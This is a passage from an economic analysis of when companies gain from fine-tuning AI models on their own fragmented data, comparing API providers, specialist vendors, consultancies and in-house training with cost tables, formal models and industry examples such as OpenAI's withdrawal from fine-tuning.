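Much of the saving attributed to fine-tuning comes from replacing an expensive general model with a cheaper open-weight one. When Chen and colleagues compared Thomson's running costs with those of other models, they used Alibaba's public prices to estimate the cost of both Thomson and the original Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 therefore already had Thomson's low price per token before it was trained on Thomson Reuters' archive.

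Harvey similarly says that training Tenet improved performance while keeping cost stable. Tenet is cheaper than many general models mainly because its base model, Kimi K3, is cheaper.

A fair estimate should therefore include the untrained open-weight model as a third option. In the example, moving from Astra to untrained GLM-5.3 would save $0.42 per task, while moving to the insurer's own model would save $0.45. If GLM-5.3 is good enough for the job without training, training it saves only another $0.03 per task. Otherwise, training may make the full $0.45 saving possible. C3 AI's programming language is probably such a case, since even much larger general models struggled with it.

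Even when training does make a cheap model good enough, the saving may owe nothing to private data, as with Harvey's cheaper document tables.

The published evidence on how much fine-tuned models save in everyday use is weak. Harvey's figures for cheaper tables and searches come from research tests, which don't show what it saves on customers' work. Thomson Reuters cites running costs as a reason for building Thomson, but *Why we built Thomson* includes no figure for savings. Comparing the full bill for the same work before and after the change, including idle servers and staff, would settle much of the question of when fine-tuning pays. Intercom is well placed to publish such a comparison, since it already uses Apex on a large scale.

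### The value of better answers

Better answers can be worth more than lower running costs. A simple way to estimate v is to multiply the reduction in the error rate by the average cost of an error. If the insurer's model makes one fewer mistake per 100 claims and each mistake costs $20 to correct, v is $0.20 per claim. This lowers the break-even volume from 3.33 million tasks to 2.31 million, or from 20 million to 5.5 million when the comparison is with GPT-6.2 Sol.

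The company has to measure v against the general model it would otherwise use. For a law firm that could rent Opus 4.8 and connect it to the same databases Thomson uses, v would be close to zero.

At high volume, even a small v can pay for a lot of training. Intercom's resolution rate rose by 2 percentage points. If a conversation that goes to a human costs $5 (an invented figure), that improvement is worth $0.10 per conversation. At two million conversations a week, it is worth about $10 million a year, enough to pay for a substantial training programme even if running costs didn't fall. A company with 50,000 conversations a year would gain $5,000, less than the cost of two months' hosting at Costbench's price.

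## Does fragmented data favour specialist vendors in theory?

Fragmented data removes much of the API providers' advantage of scale, but a specialist vendor benefits only if it can reuse its work across clients. Reuse is most likely when companies in the same industry have data that is messy in similar ways. If an insurer's data has problems that other insurers' data doesn't, its own staff will probably do the work more cheaply. If every company has the same problems, an API provider can solve them once for everyone.

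### One model for many customers

API providers can share the cost of a model among a huge number of customers. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to develop. With 100,000 customers, each one's share is $10,000, while a specialist with 50 clients would have to charge each of them $20 million. Preparing one insurer's claims, however, does nothing for a hospital:

cost per customer = shared cost / number of customers + cost of work done for that customer alone

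Adding customers shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. If an insurer's data costs $1 million to prepare, an API provider's size barely reduces that cost.

Economists have studied a similar problem in earlier technologies. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) introduced the term "general purpose technologies" for those with uses throughout the economy, such as the steam engine and the electric motor. Such a technology is often of little use to a business until the business adapts it. *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1996) calls this costly work by users "co-invention".

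Researchers followed 12,545 American workplaces that used mainframe computers in 1989 until 1994, as networks of smaller, cheaper machines became a serious alternative. Many were slow to switch. The cost of adapting explained the delay better than two popular explanations, which the researchers rejected: that computer makers had locked in their customers, and that computing departments were obstructing change. Workplaces with complex or unusual applications had the most to reinvent, and they couldn't easily reduce that cost by buying software on the open market.

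An insurer with 40 years of its own claim codes is in much the same position. But programmers in the 1990s had to do the adapting by hand, and AI agents can now do much of the technical work, so co-invention may be cheaper.

Baseten describes most business work as a long tail of private edge cases and unusual data formats, and says a company needs to train an open-weight model to handle them. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten argues that AI laboratories organised to serve one model to many customers can't follow specialists into this kind of training. Part of what Baseten sells is making open models outperform closed ones for its customers.

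O'Neill is right that a vendor can't simply reuse a model trained on one insurer's files for every other customer. But the technical obstacle is modest, because an API provider could keep a single base model on its servers and add a small LoRA adapter for each customer. Staff time is the larger cost, and API providers can hire people too. The argument therefore shows at most that API providers have no advantage of scale in this work, which doesn't explain why a specialist would be cheaper.

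### What a specialist can reuse

A specialist that starts from nothing with each client has no advantage of scale either. If each client costs $1 million to serve, fifty clients cost $50 million. Haldar observes in *O Moat, Where Art Thou?* that almost all AI startups want to sell a product but end up as consultants, because each company they build for is different.

Haldar says startups hope to repeat the success of Palantir, a data software company that looked like a consultancy for a decade before people noticed that it had a durable product. They try to design each project to produce something they can reuse. For a vendor to insurers, this could be a connector that reads files from a common claims system, a grader for damage assessments, or a set of practice tasks. Harvey's task environments are a good example, since they contain no customer data and Harvey can use them to improve a model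 it sells to every law firm.

The value of reuse depends on how much of the work is common to all companies, how much is common to one industry, and how much is unique to the client. Suppose the work would cost $1 million for an outsider doing it once. The specialist has ten insurers as clients, while the API provider has 1,000 customers but only one insurer. The insurer's own staff can do the unique part at half the cost, because they know its data. With these invented numbers, the cost of serving the insurer, in thousands of dollars, is:

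| Common to all companies | Common to insurers | Unique to this insurer | Specialist | API provider | In-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 50 | 50 | 145 | 101 | 975 |
| 200 | 600 | 200 | 280 | 800 | 900 |
| 100 | 100 | 800 | 820 | 900 | 600 |

The API provider is cheapest in the first row, the specialist in the second and the insurer's own staff in the third, yet the data could be equally fragmented in all three. To predict who will do the work, it is therefore more useful to know how closely a company's data problems resemble other companies' than how severe those problems are.

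The specialist's advantage in the second row also depends on having more insurers as clients than the API provider has. If the API provider signed up ten insurers too, its cost would fall to $260,000 per insurer, slightly less than the specialist's. Specialists therefore need to win clients in an industry before the API providers do.

Confidentiality limits reuse further. The vendor can take its connector to a second insurer, but it probably can't train the second insurer's model on the first one's claims. It's less clear whether the vendor can reuse a grader, because a rubric for good settlements may contain the first insurer's private rules about when to pay. Reuse is valuable because clients in one industry are similar, but they are usually also competitors, so the first client has a reason to forbid it or to ask for a discount in return.

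Bresnahan describes the reuse of inventions as a source of increasing returns for society. The inventor may receive only a small part of those returns. If the first vendor spends $600,000 learning how insurers' data works and its staff then move to a rival, the rival gets much of that knowledge for the cost of their salaries.

### Sharing revenue with the maker of the base model

A specialist that builds on an API provider's model also has to share the revenue. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model this as a game between a generalist, who makes the model, and a specialist, who adapts it to one industry:

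1. The two firms agree on what fraction of the revenue each will get.
2. The generalist chooses how much to spend on the general model, which sets its performance.
3. The specialist chooses how much to spend on improving it, and the firms divide the revenue.

In the paper's example, the generalist gets 80% of revenue and develops the model to a performance of 21. The specialist then raises performance to 25. Revenue equals performance, so the generalist receives 20 and the specialist 5, before costs.

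If *d* is the generalist's fraction, the profits are:

generalist's profit = d × revenue − cost of the general model

specialist's profit = (1 − d) × revenue − cost of adapting it

Each firm invests until a further improvement would cost more than its own share of the extra revenue. A firm with a small share therefore stops early. Laufer and colleagues work out the case in which costs rise with the square of the improvement, c₀ × (general performance)² for the generalist and c₁ × (added performance)² for the specialist. The best choices are then:

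general performance = d / (2c₀)

added performance = (1 − d) / (2c₁)

For example, let c₀ be 1/60 and c₁ be 1/120, so that the specialist can make a given improvement for half the cost. Measuring revenue and profit in millions of dollars gives:

| Generalist's share | General performance | Added by specialist | Revenue | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
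| Two-thirds | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| One-third | 10 | 40 | 50 | 15 | 20 |

A generalist that could dictate the terms would take two-thirds of the revenue. The remaining third would give the specialist a reason to improve the product, which would raise the generalist's profit from $15 million to $20 million. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which lets outside developers make iPhone apps and shares in the revenue.

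With these cost curves, a dominant generalist leaves the specialist a share only if the specialist's costs are lower (c₁ < c₀). Messy data raises c₁ by making adaptation more expensive. If it raised the specialist's costs by half in the example, the generalist's preferred share would rise from 67% to 80%. Fragmentation can therefore weaken a specialist's position even when no one else can do the work.

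Specialists may also leave the work undone. When Laufer and colleagues add more industries, they find that each specialist does one of three things. A contributor improves the model, a free-rider sells it unchanged, and an abstainer stays out of the market. The choice depends largely on whether the specialist's share of revenue would cover its fixed costs before it has made any improvement, and whether the first small improvement would earn more than it costs.

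A specialist that meets both conditions contributes, one that meets only the first free-rides, and one that meets neither abstains. When data is fragmented, the specialist will probably find that fixed costs are too high at first but improvements are worthwhile. It then contributes only if some larger investment would make a profit overall. An insurer whose records need $1 million of preparation may find no vendor willing to do the job at a price the insurer can afford.

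Two assumptions limit how far the model applies to today's market. First, the generalist can't do the adapting itself. In the example, one firm that did both jobs at the same costs would build a general performance of 30, add 60 and make $45 million. That is more than the two separate firms make together in any row of the table, because a single firm receives the full return on every improvement. This gives an API provider a good theoretical reason to hire its own industry experts, if they are as efficient as the specialist's.

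The other assumption is that the specialist earns nothing if it rejects the deal, but it could adapt a free open-weight model instead. If that model already had a performance of 10, the specialist in the example could add 60, keep all $70 million of revenue and make a profit of $40 million, so it would reject every split in the table. In practice, rivals could adapt the same model and push down the specialist's price, but the option still gives specialists much more bargaining power than they have in the game.

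### Which customers would pay for fine-tuning

Another model looks at the customers. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, ask how a single seller would price a model when customers differ in how many tasks they have and how much they value accuracy. The quality of each answer is:

quality = (input tokens)^α × (output tokens)^β × (b + z)^γ

Here b is the quality of the base model, z is the amount of fine-tuning, and the exponents describe how quickly the benefit of each diminishes. The two contributions add together, so a better base model reduces the need for fine-tuning.

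The important characteristic of a customer is a single number that combines value and volume:

θ = value per task × (number of tasks)^(1 − α − β)

Fine-tuning is worthwhile only for customers with θ above a threshold, which rises with both the base model's quality and the cost of fine-tuning. In the paper's numerical example, where all three exponents are 1/4, doubling the base model's quality raises the threshold by 19%, and doubling the cost of fine-tuning raises it by 41%. Volume can make up for low value, since a customer with four times as many tasks needs only half the value per task.

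This fits Intercom's case, where high volume made a small improvement valuable. Under the model, fine-tuning will probably be worth its cost to fewer customers as general models improve.

Prices also affect who fine-tunes. If the seller in the example charged only its costs, customers with θ above 1/2 would fine-tune. A monopolist sets prices that raise the threshold to 2/3, so customers with θ between 1/2 and 2/3 go without fine-tuning. A specialist with an open-weight model could serve them at a lower price.

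A monopolist would also leave more room for competitors among smaller customers than among large ones. In the same example, customers at the 2/3 threshold pay a third more than cost for each token, while the largest customer pays no markup on tokens but a higher upfront fee. Including the fee, customers at the threshold pay twice what it costs to serve them, while the largest pays 12% more than cost. A specialist would therefore find it easier to undercut the monopolist's price for mid-sized companies than for large ones, but mid-sized companies have fewer tasks over which to spread the cost of preparing their data.

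Bergemann and colleagues leave out that preparation cost. They assume that all customers have fine-tuning data ready to use, and suggest adding limits on data as an extension of the model. Fragmented data would probably raise the threshold further, especially for customers with few tasks.

A later presentation by Bergemann and colleagues adds competition between a proprietary leader and open-source models that anyone can buy at cost. Customers with a low θ use the open models, and those with a high θ use the leader's. But the researchers assume that fine-tuning helps the leader's model more, and for their main result they assume it doesn't help the open models at all. Composer and Narwhal both started from open-weight models and improved a great deal with further training, so we can learn little from this result about specialists that work the same way.

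### API providers moving into applications

Both formal models treat the API provider as a company that sells general models, but providers may not stay in that business for long. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that it is a poor business to stay in because leading models do similar work and customers can switch easily, so competition should eventually push prices down to the cost of running the models. They cite estimates that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that over five years at a 5% net margin, the industry would need $16–32 trillion of revenue a year.

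They expect the laboratories to escape by selling applications and AI "digital workers". A customer can swap one model for another quite quickly, but it is much harder to replace a system that has accumulated the customer's documents, past conversations, tests, working methods and fine-tuning.

On this view, fragmented data attracts API providers. An insurer that has paid to connect eight systems to one provider's agents won't want to pay again to switch to another's, so the provider might do the work at a loss to win the customer. Haldar notes that the large model companies can use revenue from token sales to pay for engineers at customers' offices, while a startup has to charge for them.

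That subsidy is hard to justify at low margins. An engineer who costs $300,000 a year pays for herself if she brings in $600,000 of extra token sales at a 50% margin, but at a 5% margin she would have to bring in $6 million. If Narayanan and Kapur are right about future prices, providers can afford such subsidies only for very large customers, or for those they expect to charge more later.

Cheap general models would also help specialists, which buy them as an input. Leading models may be less interchangeable than Narayanan and Kapur suggest. On Vals AI's legal test, Gemini 4 Argon completed nearly four times as many tasks as GPT-6 Astra. A provider whose model was clearly the best at an industry's work could charge more for it without building applications, at least until competitors caught up.

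Narayanan and Kapur see obstacles to their own prediction. Much company data sits in software from firms such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, where AI laboratories can't easily reach it. Microsoft and other established software companies can add AI to products their customers already pay for. Large buyers may also insist on being able to take their data elsewhere. So the winner in an industry could be the company that already runs its databases, rather than a new specialist or an API provider in the usual sense.

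In their mainframe study, Bresnahan and Greenstein found that the complexity of a customer's own systems explained slow switching better than vendor lock-in did. This gives some reason to doubt that contracts alone will hold customers. If the same is true of AI, an insurer can protect itself by keeping its cleaned data, tests and database descriptions in a form that another vendor can use. The same precaution applies to specialists, which have as much reason as API providers to make themselves hard to replace.

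### How easily competitors can copy a data advantage

Even a specialist with a strong position in an industry may struggle to keep it. From the New World's *Why You're Wrong About AI Data* argues that the first company to turn a hidden business process into usable data makes the work easier for the second. The first has to work out what to collect and how to measure it, while the second can study the finished product and use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. For example, OpenAI used specialised data to give ChatGPT its friendly manner, and every major laboratory soon had a similar assistant.

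More data may not protect the leader either. From the New World quotes the investor Martin Casado as saying that an extra piece of data is worth less to the leader than to a challenger. The Tencent experiment fits this, since models fine-tuned on three-quarters of the files did almost as well as those fine-tuned on all of them.

But a vendor's methods are easier to copy than an insurer's records. A rival vendor can learn how to build a claims model, and it may be able to buy access to the first vendor's product and train on the answers. It can't get an insurer's past claims that way, and it can't easily train on the answers of a model that only the insurer's staff use. The insurer is therefore more likely to have a lasting data advantage than a vendor that sells its product to anyone and has no right to keep the claims.

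The insurer's advantage depends partly on what its competitors do. Companies have mostly been reluctant to let AI developers train on their data, but Narayanan and Kapur point out that a developer needs only one willing customer in each sector to get started. If a rival insurer sells access to a million car claims, a general model may learn most of what car claims have in common. Our insurer's records would then be valuable mainly for what is unusual about its customers and rules.

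### Training in-house

A company that trains its own model keeps control of its records and avoids the risk that a vendor will reuse its methods for a competitor. It also owns the finished model, so no vendor can raise the price once the company depends on it. Open-weight models make in-house training more realistic because the company no longer needs to develop a general model or negotiate with someone who has.

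A company that does the work in-house knows its data better than an API provider would, but it can't spread the costs over many customers as the provider can. It has to pay for connectors, training software and experts that it may use for only one project. A vendor can move the same experts to its next client, while a small insurer would have to keep them on the payroll or lose them. Thomson Reuters could justify a permanent team because it sells the results to its own customers.

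Companies in the mainframe study mostly avoided writing their own important software. Bresnahan and Greenstein found that, of the main programs each workplace reported in 1989, a third of workplaces had written none and half had written fewer than 10%. A minority had written a large proportion. Most companies bought the main programs and still had to adapt their business to them, so they rarely faced a pure choice between buying and building.

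The same division may suit AI. In the third row of the cost table, where most of the work is unique to the insurer, the specialist would charge at least $820,000 to do everything, and the insurer could do it alone for $600,000. If the insurer bought the common parts from the specialist at cost and did the rest itself, the total would be $420,000. The combination is also cheaper in the second row, at $180,000 compared with $280,000 for the specialist alone. Specialists would still have a business, but mainly in selling tools and expertise to companies that do their own training.

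## Which firms are doing the work?

API providers, specialist vendors, data owners and consultancies are all doing some of the work, though consultancies are missing from the argument for specialist vendors. OpenAI and Anthropic have set up businesses that send engineers into companies to connect general models to scattered records, apparently without training on those records. Specialists do a lot of training, but many of their best-known clients are software companies, whose data is probably tidier than an insurer's. Some large data owners train models themselves, and most companies don't seem to fine-tune at all.

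### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI used to let any customer upload examples, train a version of one of its models and use the result through the API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page sets out how the company is ending this self-serve service:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start.
- From 2 July 2026, organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days could not train another.
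- From 6 January 2027, no customer will be able to start a new training job.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. In April, OpenAI gave customers six months' notice that it would shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini on 23 October 2026. For most of them, it recommended switching to a newer general model.

In an email to developers that Sawers quotes, OpenAI said its reason was that newer models such as GPT-5.5 followed instructions and formats much better and that prompting had become cheaper and faster.

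This is probably true for many customers. An insurer that once fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to return the date, cause and cost of each claim in a fixed format can now ask a general model for that format. But OpenAI's customers couldn't find out whether fine-tuning would improve its newest models. According to a user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum, customers could train only GPT-4.1 variants on examples and only o4-mini with reinforcement learning. They had to choose between a fine-tuned older model and a newer one as it was. Even if most preferred the newer one, a fine-tuned GPT-5.5 might still have been better than a plain one.

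OpenAI also had business reasons to stop. It has to keep an old base model on its servers for as long as it serves the fine-tuned versions, and those servers could be running newer models. Louie Peters (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Wall Street Race to Build the AI Deployment Layer*, described computing capacity that May as the main limit on AI growth. Another user in the forum thread guessed that fine-tuning might return once OpenAI had chips to spare. Customers also spend less on tokens when they train a small model to replace a large one.

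OpenAI seems to have been cutting back its self-serve tools more generally. In June 2026 it also announced the end of Agent Builder, Evals (its platform for testing how well models do a task) and a store for reusable prompts. Better general models don't remove the need for testing, so they can't be the whole reason for these closures.

Google and Amazon kept selling fine-tuning, which suggests that better models haven't made it pointless. Both companies rent out computing as well as models, so they earn money from training even when the customer ends up with a cheaper model. OpenAI depends much more on sales of its own general models. The most likely explanation for its decision to stop selling fine-tuning is that better models reduced demand from ordinary customers, and serving the rest wasn't worth the chips and staff time.

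Some of those remaining customers have serious uses for training. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring software, making a similar point. Voss says a small group of companies such as Cursor is training models more than ever, with its own specialists and chips, while everyone else improves the harness. Neither group has much use for a simple service that trains old models.

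### Customisation still on sale

In May 2026, Sawers reported that companies could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through its Vertex AI service and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. Customers would need to check which versions they can train, because a service limited to old models would have the same weakness as OpenAI's.

Amazon offers the most ambitious product of this kind, Nova Forge. Customers can start from a partly trained model and mix their own records with training data that Amazon selected, according to the company's launch notice, *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025). The mixing should limit forgetting, which SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025) describes as a growing problem for companies that train on their own data.

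Customers can also use reinforcement learning with graders that run in their own systems. For example, an insurer could score a model's attempts against its claims database without copying the database into a training set.

Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) lists Reddit, Sony, Booking.com and Nomura Research Institute among Nova Forge's first customers. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, told Axios that clients keep asking for a model "that actually just understands my data". Amazon sells them the means to build one, but they have to prepare the data themselves, so the product suits companies that already have people to do it.

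Amazon has also begun to supply base models that customers can download. In December 2026 it announced an open-weight model called Ergo (Moore, 2026, *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model*). The French company Mistral has also released an open-weight model, Mistral Medium 3.5. It can run on four chips, Peters reports, so a company with modest equipment could run it in-house.

Since March 2026, Microsoft's Foundry service has offered open-weight models that run on software from Fireworks, a specialist that trains and hosts models. Customers can also bring models they have already fine-tuned. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), an investor's analysis, notes that Microsoft keeps the billing and the customer relationship while Fireworks does the technical work. At launch, Microsoft excluded the service from its promise to keep European customers' data in Europe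 and barred its use for payment-card data.

### Engineers inside client companies

On 11 May 2026, four days after it closed fine-tuning to new organisations, OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which places engineers inside client companies to choose a few important processes and build AI systems for them. OpenAI (2026) says that it majority-owns and controls the business, and that the business started with more than $4 billion from OpenAI's partners and about 150 engineers and deployment specialists from Tomoro, a consulting firm OpenAI had agreed to buy. In July the business agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, which brought it to hundreds of engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

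Anthropic announced a similar business with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs a week before OpenAI's announcement. The business is for mid-sized companies, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the staff to build AI systems themselves, according to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026). It launched in July as Ode, with $1.5 billion. Ode uses rivals' models only where it can't use Claude, according to Dina's *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (2026).

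Both companies have kept expanding this work. Ode bought a consultancy in August, according to Hornstein's *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*. Anthropic and the investment firm Hg also plan a European consultancy with offices in London and Berlin, according to *Anthropic partners with Hg to launch European AI consultancy* (The News International, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Google is recruiting engineers for client work too.

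These engineers deal directly with fragmented data. Peters, whose company sells such services, says somebody has to map a business's approval steps, customer exceptions and permissions, and connect its systems. API providers are now paying people to do this work by hand, although the argument for specialist vendors assumes that these providers won't do it.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to be training models on what they find at client companies. OpenAI's announcement describes connecting its models to a client's data, tools, controls and processes, and Anthropic's describes building "Claude-powered systems". Neither mentions fine-tuning. Their engineers may train models for some clients, but the businesses they announced mainly sell retrieval, tools and harnesses.

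Staff at the Spanish bank BBVA had worked for months on an AI tool for analysing credit risk before an OpenAI engineer helped them redesign it, adding agents that check other agents' work. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to Zhao, in *全力推动企业部署AI* (2026), a Chinese report on a Wall Street Journal story. That would cut the error rate by about half, apparently without changing any model's parameters. The figure comes from an executive at BBVA, which has an interest in the result because it is a founding partner of the Deployment Company. Zhao doesn't say how the bank measured accuracy. Still, a company whose first system works poorly should probably fix it before paying for training.

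The main limit on these businesses is staff. Zhao reports that OpenAI usually places one to five engineers with a client for a few months to several years. If the Deployment Company had 400 engineers working in teams of three, and spent six months on each client, it could serve about 270 clients a year. Its investment and consulting partners own or back more than 2,000 businesses, so reaching all of them would take more than seven years, even with no other clients. In November 2026, such ventures were still working out how to charge clients and hire enough engineers, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*.

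How these firms charge could affect whether they fine-tune. If a client pays Ode for results, Ode has a reason to use whatever works best, including an open-weight model trained on the client's records. But Anthropic earns more when clients use Claude. Peters expects consultancies tied to an AI lab to have trouble always recommending the best model for the job. An independent specialist can use its independence as a selling point, provided it doesn't favour a particular model itself.

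Large consultancies have far more people for this work than the laboratories do. Peters reports that Accenture is training about 30,000 staff to use Claude and that Deloitte is certifying 15,000. Anthropic leaves most of the work for its largest corporate clients to such firms, and McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini have invested in OpenAI's business. Consultants may know less about AI than the laboratories' engineers, but they have often worked with the client's systems for years. If dealing with fragmented data mainly takes patient work by people the client already trusts, consultancies are strong competitors for that work.

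### Firms that sell training

Several specialist vendors sell training. Thinking Machines' Tinker service charges by the token and leaves the customer to write the training program. Fireworks and Baseten sell training and also run the finished models. Applied Compute, Harvey's partner, does more of the work for its clients.

With all of these firms, the customer supplies the data or pays to have it created. The firms differ more in what they let the customer keep. Fireworks doesn't let customers export the parameters of models they train there, according to Activant Capital, so a customer that leaves has to train again. Baseten lets customers keep the parameters and code. Oumi, a startup in Seattle, also gives customers the training data and the exact training recipe, according to PYMNTS's *Companies Want to Own Their AI, Not Rent It* (2026).

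Activant Capital expects firms that are hard to leave to earn more in the long run. Investors may be right to favor them, but a client should want a firm it can leave easily. The insurer should ask for the model's parameters before it signs, because it could otherwise spend a million dollars preparing its claims data and then find that the model works only on one vendor's servers.

Most of the clients these firms advertise are unlike our insurer. Fireworks names Cursor, Notion, Perplexity and Shopify, all technology companies. Much of their useful data comes from their own products and is already digital, and they employ engineers who can prepare it. The gains they report are often in speed. Notion, for example, says a fine-tuned model cut its response time from 2 seconds to 0.35. The vendors' growth is therefore good evidence of demand for specialised models, but weak evidence that fragmented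 data creates that demand.

One of Oumi's clients, a large American bank, is closer to the original argument. The company says the bank used Oumi's platform to help modernise 100 million lines of old code after a general AI system failed about half of its translation tests. This is Oumi's own case study, and PYMNTS gives no pass rate for the trained model.

Even people who sell model training don't recommend it for every problem. In advice summarised by Sequoia, Lin Qiao of Fireworks tells companies to use retrieval or a fuller prompt when a model lacks facts. Qiao recommends training on examples when the format or behaviour is wrong, training on preferences for matters of taste, and reinforcement learning for specialised tasks. If the problem is speed or cost, a smaller model can learn from a larger one. On this advice, an insurer whose only problem is that its records sit in eight systems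 needs better search rather than fine-tuning.

### Industry vendors and data owners

Harvey trains models and sells law firms access to them through its own product. It bought or generated the training material, so the law firms don't supply their files. According to Sequoia, Harvey did its research with a team of seven and relied on outside partners for other parts of the work. A specialist in one industry evidently doesn't need a large lab of its own.

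Thomson Reuters owns its archive, trained its Thomson model on it, and charges lawyers and accountants for products that use the model. It is hard to classify because it is both a data owner and an industry vendor.

Morgan Stanley is a better example of a company that trains for its own use. It fine-tuned its DevGen.AI tool on its own code to explain programs in old languages such as Cobol in plain English, so that its developers can rewrite them. PYMNTS reports that the tool has reviewed more than 9 million lines of code and saved about 15,000 developers an estimated 280,000 hours, or about 19 hours each. The estimate is Morgan Stanley's own, and a general model might have saved some of that time.

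This table sets out who supplies the data, who ends up with the model and who earns money from it:

| Firm | Source of the data | Who has the trained model | Who earns money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Client | Fireworks hosts it, without export | Fireworks, from training and use |
| Baseten | Client | Client | Baseten, mainly from running it |
| Applied Compute, for Harvey | Harvey's legal tasks | Harvey, presumably | Applied Compute, from Harvey |
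| Harvey | Public, synthetic and expert material | Harvey | Harvey, from law firms |
| Thomson Reuters | Its own archive and experts | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters, from subscribers |
| Morgan Stanley | Its own code | Morgan Stanley | Nobody outside; the bank saves staff time |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | Client | Usually no new model | The Deployment Company and OpenAI |

Only Fireworks, Baseten and similar firms fit the prediction that outside specialists will train models on clients' private data, and they usually rely on the client to make sense of that data first. The people who go into a company and sort out its records tend to work for consultancies or the AI labs' new businesses, and they mostly connect those records to general models.

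Some software vendors have moved towards specialising after trying to compete with general models. Forrester, a market research firm, notes that Databricks stopped work on its general DBRX model because of the cost, and that ServiceNow stopped updating its own model and now supports other companies' models. Optimizely launched models for marketing.

### How many companies fine-tune

Fine-tuning appears to be uncommon. Forrester's analysts say the moment for fine-tuned models has arrived, but they describe new ones as "a relative trickle" across most companies and give no percentage.

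The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers for *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* and found that companies had fine-tuned only 9% of the models they had in production. Its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* found that open-weight models handled 13% of companies' AI work, down from 19% six months earlier. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, so it benefits if companies believe that others prefer closed models. Both surveys also predate Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which gave companies much better models to fine-tune.

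More recent figures come from usage and revenue. According to a Fireworks figure reported by Activant Capital, more than 95% of the tokens Fireworks processes come from models that customers have fine-tuned on their own data. The figure covers only Fireworks' customers, so it doesn't measure how common fine-tuning is overall, and a few very large customers such as Cursor could account for much of it.

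Some of the figures also conflict. Activant Capital says that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, handles 5–10% of the world's AI tokens, and that Fireworks processes about nine times as many as OpenRouter. If both were right, Fireworks would handle 45–90% of all AI tokens, which isn't credible given how many people use OpenAI's and Google's models. Either at least one figure must be badly wrong, or the companies must count tokens differently.

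In OpenRouter's own data, open-weight models process the most tokens, but closed models account for most of the revenue. OpenRouter doesn't host fine-tuned models and attracts many startups and experimenters, so this data can't show what large companies do with their private data.

Revenue gives a rough idea of scale. By August 2026, Fireworks and Together AI had each passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic had passed $44 billion by May, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that Peters cites. That is about 20 times the two specialists' combined revenue, some of which comes from hosting models that nobody has fine-tuned.

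Revenue understates how much work fine-tuned models do, because they are usually cheaper. If general and fine-tuned models each did half of all tasks, and fine-tuned models cost a tenth as much per task, they would bring in about 9% of the revenue. Companies that train and run their own models may not show up in vendors' revenue. A better survey would ask a random sample of companies what share of their AI tasks they do with fine-tuned models, whose data those models were trained on, and who trained them.
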